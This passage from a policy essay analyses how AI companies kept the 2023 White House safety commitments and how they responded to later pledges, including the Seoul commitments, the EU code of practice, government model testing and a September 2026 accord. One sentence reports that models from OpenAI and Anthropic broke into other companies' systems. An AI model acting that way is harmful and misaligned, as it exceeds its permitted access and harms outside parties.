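The scores measure what a company disclosed, and the companies had promised public disclosure only in the sixth commitment. Even the red-teaming scores depend on disclosure. Salesforce reported 21 exercises but received no points for them, because it did not explain which risks they covered or how the outside testers worked. Cohere received a point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge at the DEF CON hacker convention.

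That event was in August 2023, a month before Cohere signed. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got the same point for the same event, so none of the four earned it for something they did after signing. Other points rest on even older work. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 source, and both of Meta's points for helping with society's large problems rest on pages from 2022. The pledge did not require companies to start anything new, so it was fair to count work they were already doing as keeping the promise, but that work is not evidence that the promise changed their behaviour.

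Wang and colleagues also had to apply the same questions to very different businesses. They gave eight companies all four points for watermarking because those companies' main models did not produce sound or images. Scale AI got no credit for red-teaming OpenAI's GPT-4 because the question was about a company's own models. Microsoft's score depended partly on Phi-4, a small model it built itself, though much of its business ran on OpenAI's models.

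Inflection's score is especially hard to interpret. The researchers assessed the company as of the end of 2024, but many of their sources dated from 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman still ran it. Only Google and Inflection got the point for giving a safety team real authority. Inflection earned it with a policy from October 2023, five months before most of its staff left for Microsoft.

The scope clause also makes the scores harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without first deciding whether the pledge covered it. Inflection may never have built a model stronger than the July 2023 frontier. If it didn't, several of its zeros are for commitments that didn't apply to it.

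### Two earlier checks

Journalists had looked for changes sooner. For the first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven first-round companies what they had done about each promise. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and reporting to the public. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another anniversary review, called adherence "patchy".

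Heikkilä asked the companies what they had done, which let them describe unpublished work but meant relying on their own accounts. Inflection's silence is weak evidence about its motives in 2023, because the people who had decided to sign had left by the time she asked.

An even earlier assessment came out around the time of the British AI Safety Summit. Six companies published safety policies on 27 October 2023 at the request of Britain's technology secretary, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published its own list of 42 recommended practices the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues compared the companies' policies with that list. They gave each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a practice it might meet and none for a practice it failed to meet.

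| Company | UK practices, October 2023 | White House promises, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80.0% |
| Google (DeepMind in the UK review) | 75% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83.3% |
| Amazon | 58% | 66.7% |
| Meta | 48% | 66.7% |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable because the questions differ, but the order is more useful. Both groups ranked the same four companies ahead of Amazon and Meta, and the gap already existed three months after the White House ceremony. This suggests that the later scores mostly reflect lasting differences between the companies rather than changes the pledge caused.

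Some of those differences come from business models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues marked Meta down most on securing model weights and preventing misuse. The government had noted that developers who publish weights have fewer ways to prevent misuse. Microsoft lost points on its plans for managing more capable models because it only referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished. Amazon's answer was short, and the reviewers took points off for leaving out subjects such as outside audits.

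The UK reviewers worked quickly and asked for criticism of their method. A high score was also meaningful only if the government's list was a good standard. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, found most of the list's requests fine but criticised the absence of independent risk assessments. It judged that none of the companies' policies was "close to adequate", though some were much better than others.

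### Chemical plants and power companies

Researchers have studied similar promises in older industries, where results were easier to measure. After the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India, Canada's chemical industry association created Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental principles for its members. Its American counterpart adopted the programme in 1988. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used official records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members improved their relative environmental performance more slowly. They concluded that such a programme is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from its reputation without doing the work it requires.

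King and Lenox had two advantages over the AI studies. American law required large plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the programme, so King and Lenox did not depend on what members chose to publish. They could also follow companies over time and compare members with companies that never joined. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. An equivalent test would apply their 30 questions to documents from before July 2023 and to companies such as xAI that never signed.

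The second comparison is between early and late joiners of Climate Challenge, a 1995–2000 programme in which American electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found that the early joiners made more substantial efforts to cut emissions, while the late joiners' participation was more symbolic. The early joiners had also been under more political pressure and were better connected to the industry's trade association.

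Even in that programme, a utility that depended heavily on regulators had a strategic reason to join early and a reason to deliver results, so joining early was not simply a sign of good intentions.

### Did the first round score higher because it signed first?

The AI scores seem to fit the same pattern. The first-round companies average 69.0% and the second-round companies 44.2%, or 42.9% without Palantir's default marks for weight security. Wang and colleagues published a second-round mean of 44.6%, which includes the extra point for Scale AI. Removing the watermarking questions, where many points were automatic, widens the gap.

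| Group | All 30 questions | Without the four on watermarking |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 69.0% | 64.3% |
| First round without Inflection | 74.4% | 70.5% |
| Inflection | 36.7% | 26.9% |
| Second round | 44.2% | 36.1% |

The first-round companies had about seven more weeks to act, but both groups had at least 15 months before scoring ended, so the difference is too small to matter. Wang and colleagues suggested instead that the promises suited the first group's businesses better.

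The gap in scores also matches membership of the Frontier Model Forum. All six members signed in the first round, and they took the top six places. Inflection, the only first-round company outside the Forum, scored below the second-round average. If signing early had been enough to produce a high score, Inflection should have done better. But it is only one company, and it had lost most of its staff, so its score cannot settle the question.

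Forum membership raised the scores directly by earning each member two points for sharing information, but this explains little of the gap. Without the two information-sharing questions for every company, the Forum members' mean falls from 74.4% to 72.6% and the other ten companies' mean rises from 40.3% to 42.1%, which still leaves a gap of about 30 percentage points.

Size alone doesn't explain the scores well. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, scored lowest, while OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Amazon and Meta despite being much smaller. Size may have helped a little among the companies that signed in the second round. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored above the startups in that group, but Adobe did no better than Stability AI.

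A better explanation is that developing large general-purpose models led companies both to sign early and to score highly. The White House began with companies that built such models. These companies also had red teams, technical reports and expensive weights to protect, so they had more to disclose. Being in that business probably also led them to join the Forum. The utilities could largely choose when to join Climate Challenge, but there is no evidence that Adobe or IBM turned down a chance to sign in July, so their signing later is weak evidence about their enthusiasm.

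Political pressure could still have mattered. The four companies that attended the White House meeting in May 2023 were among the most visible in AI, and they have the four highest scores. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found a similar pattern among the early utilities, but sincere commitment would explain the high scores just as well as knowing that officials were watching.

### Telling a sincere signer from a strategic one

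The two kinds of signer behave alike whenever a promise matches their commercial interest. OpenAI had good reason to protect its model weights from theft, whether or not it worried about weapons. Companies also had business reasons to publish their models' abilities and to test chatbots for behavior that could embarrass them. Wang and colleagues awarded most of their points for keeping promises of this kind, so a high total is only modest evidence of sincerity.

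Promises that are harder to keep should make the companies' motives easier to tell apart, but companies can abandon such promises for different reasons. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The White House commitments had never included such a pledge. Some of the companies now made pausing depend on what their competitors did. A company that never intended to pause would welcome that condition, but so might one that had meant its pledge and came to think that pausing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead.

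The index also allows a rough comparison with companies that never signed at the White House. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta came fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which had signed, received failing grades. But in the previous edition, xAI had ranked fourth and Meta sixth. A ranking that changes so quickly is unlikely to be good evidence about a signature from three years earlier. Careful companies may also have been more willing to sign.

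A broken promise is somewhat better evidence of why a company signed than a kept one, as long as the promise applied to the company, would have cost little to keep and would have been visible if kept. The missing bug bounties come closest to meeting these conditions. They make it less likely that IBM or Nvidia went through the text after signing and worked to satisfy each promise. They do not show that either company intended to deceive, since a large company can sign in good faith and then never assign anybody to carry out what it promised.

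Evidence of sincerity would be a burdensome step that a company took only because of the pledge. Companies are best placed to identify such steps. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories could publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done about each promise and what they had changed. The White House did not ask for one in 2023. Anthropic later published a page matching its promises to its actions, but the page does not show which of those actions Anthropic would have taken without the pledge.

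## Which later pledges did the same companies accept or refuse?

The companies' responses to later pledges are another way to test explanations of why they signed in 2023. Between May 2024 and September 2026, governments asked at least some of the sixteen White House signatories to accept four more sets of AI safety terms.

The Seoul column of the table is based on the British government's list as of February 2025, and the EU column is based on the European Commission's list of August 2025. A "no" means only that a company was not on the list. It may have refused, or it may not have been asked.

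| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Agreement on US government testing, by June 2026 | White House joint commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | None reported | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection | Yes | No | None reported | No |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Still negotiating | Yes |
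| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adobe | No | No | None reported | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | None reported | No |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | None reported | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | No | None reported | Yes |
| Palantir | No | No | None reported | No |
| Salesforce | No | No | None reported | No |
| Scale AI | No | No | None reported | No |
| Stability AI | No | No | None reported | No |
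| Apple | No | No | None reported | No |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted all four later pledges. Six companies accepted none, but governments aimed these pledges at developers of powerful general-purpose models, and developing such models was not the main business of any of the six. The companies that accepted only some of the pledges, especially Meta, are more informative.

### Seoul added thresholds and a deadline

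On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to new AI pledges. They included all seven first-round White House signatories, as well as IBM, Cohere and companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia was not one of the original sixteen, but had been added by the last update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

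Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out that the Seoul text built partly on the White House pledges. The text's list of good practices closely repeats all eight of them, including the pledge to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights.

The main addition was a safety framework, which each company had to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them, and explain what the company would do if a model came close to one. In the extreme case, according to the UK government, companies would "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The White House text did not link test results to release in this way.

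This promise could in principle have stopped Meta from publishing a model's weights. But each company set its own thresholds, could revise them later, and could keep details private if publishing them would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information. Meta could therefore sign without knowing whether it would ever have to withhold anything.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published frameworks of this kind before the summit, so the pledge cannot explain those. Amazon, Cohere, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline. Even if they had planned to write one anyway, they had no other particular reason to finish it that month, so the pledge probably explains at least the timing. This suggests that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would do extra work for a voluntary pledge when anyone could see whether they had done it. There is no similar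 evidence for the 2023 pledges, which set no dates.

METR later counted twelve safety policies, including Nvidia's but none from IBM or Inflection. By then, Inflection had lost most of its researchers. IBM's models were smaller than the leaders', and it may have decided that the promise did not yet apply to it, though the text it had signed included a fixed deadline for a framework.

IBM, Nvidia and Cohere had expressed doubts about frontier risks, yet they signed a text that relied more on the idea of frontier risk than the White House commitments did. Scale AI and Stability AI had expressed no such doubts and were not on the list, so scepticism does not seem to have decided who signed.

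### The European code that Meta refused

The European Union's AI Act is a law whose duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the last applies only to the most capable models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to that group.

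Signing the code was voluntary, but the law applied to companies either way. A company that signed could use the code to show compliance. The Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It would focus on whether they followed the code, and might take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that did not sign would have to show compliance another way and could expect more questions. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. They can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be almost $5 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue.

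Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Nick Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter from more than 40 European businesses asking the Commission to delay the rules. He predicted that the code would hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies building on them.

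Google shared some of these objections and signed anyway. Its policy chief, Kent Walker, worried that the law and the code could slow European AI, and cited copyright and the exposure of trade secrets. The French developer Mistral also signed, though it had supported the call for a delay. Dislike of the code is therefore not enough to explain Meta's refusal.

Open weights might explain more of Meta's refusal. Much like the White House text, the code no longer requires a developer to secure a model's weights once they are public. But other duties, such as tracking serious incidents after a release, are harder for a company that publishes weights. Meta had more reason to worry than some other companies that did so, because the largest version of Llama 3.1 was well above the law's computing threshold, while the open models from Google and IBM were much smaller. However, Mistral also published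 weights and still signed, and Kaplan did not mention open weights in his post.

Copyright may be another reason Meta did not sign any chapter of the code. Authors were suing Meta over its use of pirated books for training, and signatories to the code agree to keep their web crawlers away from sites known for piracy. But a company that objected only to the copyright rules could still sign another chapter. xAI called the copyright chapter an overreach and signed only the safety chapter.

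Meta thus gave up a legal advantage but was still bound by the law. It may have thought the commitments more burdensome than the extra scrutiny, or wanted to stay free to argue for a narrower reading of the Act. It may also have hoped that pressure from companies and Washington would weaken the rules before the fines began. Kaplan's stated reasons are consistent with all of these explanations.

### Testing by the American government

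In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements for the US government to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Trump administration's new name for Biden's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that officials had renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

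Under the agreements, government staff can test a model before and after its release. A developer may also give them a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers measure what the model can do when it does not refuse requests. In 2023 each company had chosen its own outside testers, so government access was a much larger concession.

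Meta had not signed when the New York Times reported in late June that officials were pressing it by email to submit its most capable models for review. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) called it the last holdout among major American developers, and *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described its talks with the Commerce Department as tense. Meta did not dispute the goal or the need for an agreement. Its spokesman Francis Brennan told the Times that the company was still settling the details and hoped to sign soon (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements.

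So Meta delayed signing, and "refused" would be too strong. It is unclear whether it signed later. Neither Meta nor the department seems to have announced an agreement or its terms, and the details that Brennan mentioned are not public. Those details matter because an argument about protecting trade secrets would suggest a different motive from an argument about whether officials could delay a release.

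Meta had already accepted the general idea of such testing in November 2023, when it and other companies at the British summit agreed to give governments deeper access to future models before release. That agreement was a statement of intent, whereas CAISI was asking for an actual model.

The request was voluntary, but companies had reason to take it seriously. In the same month, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. Anthropic found the order so hard to carry out that it switched the models off worldwide. The Next Web concluded that the government's measures ranged from mild ones, such as the invitation to Meta, to harsher ones.

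### An order that Zuckerberg opposed and a framework nobody can read

Meta had also been trying to influence the rules behind these reviews. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House shelved a planned executive order on powerful new models in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks argued against it. The order would have created some oversight but no official licensing regime. One of Semafor's sources said OpenAI supported it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also reported that Zuckerberg had lobbied against it.

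President Trump signed an order on 2 June inviting developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before passing them to selected partners. The order stated that the scheme was not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the framework was meant to set rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks and intellectual property while the government had access to a model. Those rules would have been relevant to Meta if it was worried about trade secrets. Fortune (2026) reported that the thresholds for deciding which models count are classified and that the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. CBS News' *White House framework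 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still secret.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting about the framework on 4 August. The table omits the framework because attending a meeting does not show that a company agreed to take part, and the White House has published no list of participants. Even with a list, outsiders could not tell what a company had accepted because they cannot read the terms.

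The testing centre may also be becoming less politically independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model now has to consider its relations with the president's staff as well as the testers' skill.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump held a lunch at the White House for technology executives. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and some of the executives had called for slower development. Afterwards Trump released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term his administration had just adopted for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI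 signed it.

According to the nearly complete text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that break into systems.
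2. An internal team with the authority to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump described it as "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse. The FTC is the agency that could most plausibly treat a broken public promise as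 deception.

The third and fourth layers go beyond the 2023 text, which required outside experts for red-teaming but no auditor and no role for the board. The accord is weaker in other ways. It includes no promise to publish anything, and it doesn't specify what a company's controls must achieve, only that the company should show they work. The accord probably placed little burden on the signatories, since they already followed several of its practices, as Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

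Meta signed the pledge and reportedly helped to write it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the lunch. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and government officials had also helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

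Outside the White House, Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", not "the only thing that we will ever do". He said auditors would check the companies' controls and report to their boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the accord "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as already a success. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei had been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, but the text he signed did not ask anyone to do so. His signature, like Anthropic's in 2023, is weak evidence that he was satisfied with the terms.

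### Microsoft and Amazon were in the room

Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, Stan reported two days later. Their attendance does not establish that anyone offered them the document to sign, or that they declined. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, also attended, and AMD is not among the signatories either. There seems to have been no later announcement that Microsoft or Amazon had joined.

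One fairly innocent explanation for Amazon is that Bezos, its founder, has not been chief executive since 2021, so he was not the obvious person to sign for the company. Officials and reporters may also not have counted Amazon as a frontier developer. The press called Meta the last major American developer without a testing agreement, even though no one had reported one for Amazon either.

That explanation does not work for Microsoft, because its chief executive was at the lunch and the government had treated it as a frontier developer in May. Hostility to safety promises is also a poor explanation. Microsoft had already agreed to let the government test its models, which is more intrusive than hiring an auditor, and earlier in September it had published a long draft code of conduct for them. It may have objected to a particular clause or to joining a text a competitor had drafted, or it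 may not have had time to review a document written within a week. No public evidence supports one of these over the others.

xAI was not on the White House list in July 2023, but Musk had announced the company only nine days earlier. It has since signed the Seoul commitments, one chapter of the European code, a testing agreement and the September accord. These later signatures suggest that its absence in 2023 was not a refusal in principle.

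### What does Meta's pattern follow?

Meta is known to have made a choice on all four occasions, while Microsoft is not known to have made one in September. Meta signed at Seoul, refused in Europe, was slow to agree to testing and helped write the accord.

The effect on open weights explains less of this than one might expect. By June 2026 Meta's flagship, Muse Spark, was a closed model, so a wish to protect open release does not easily explain the delay over testing, although Meta later published the weights of a newer version and may have had that release in mind. Meta also signed the Seoul commitments, which could in theory have blocked an open release. The accord does not restrict the publication of weights, but it does require monitoring "during training and deployment", which a company cannot do when other people run its model on their own computers. Zuckerberg evidently did not see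 this as a problem, perhaps because he did not count a download as deployment by Meta.

Relations with the government in power also explain Meta's decisions only in part. Meta has signed voluntary texts under both Biden and Trump, so it does not sign only when it is on good terms with the government. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said he would work with Trump to push back against foreign governments that were "going after American companies", and Meta's refusal to sign the European code six months later fits that. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI also had good reasons to please Trump, and they signed the code. Closer ties to Washington also did not make Meta quick to sign in June 2026, when Trump's own officials were asking. Political advantage better explains what happened in September, when Trump was under pressure to respond to the incidents and Zuckerberg supplied a response that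 needed no new law.

Most of Meta's record is consistent with an objection to legal force. The European code was the only one of the four tied to a law with fines, and the only one Meta refused outright. Meta signed the two texts that carried no penalties. Its lobbying against the May order also fits this explanation. The testing agreements fit less well, because they were voluntary and Meta still hesitated.

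A slightly different explanation, which also covers that case, is that Meta has been most willing to sign when it would keep control over how its own models are judged. At Seoul it wrote its own thresholds. Under the accord it can choose its own auditor, who reports to Meta's directors. The European code would have required Meta to report to the Commission's AI Office, and the testing agreement would have given government staff a model to test. The evidence for this explanation is limited to four decisions by a company whose strategy and leadership changed between them. Meta may also have signed the testing agreement after all.

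The drafting of the accord is the most direct evidence. Meta's competitors probably did more than Meta to shape the 2023 text, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft in 2026. The final accord relied on internal controls, private auditors and boards, and did not include government testing, a threshold for stopping or a duty to publish. Its fourth layer also resembles Zuckerberg's promise seven weeks earlier to give Meta's independent directors a role in approving safety criteria. He needed a text that competitors and Trump would sign, so the draft may not match what he would have chosen alone. But at least four of the other five signatories had already agreed to government testing, so they would probably have accepted it if he had wanted it in the text.
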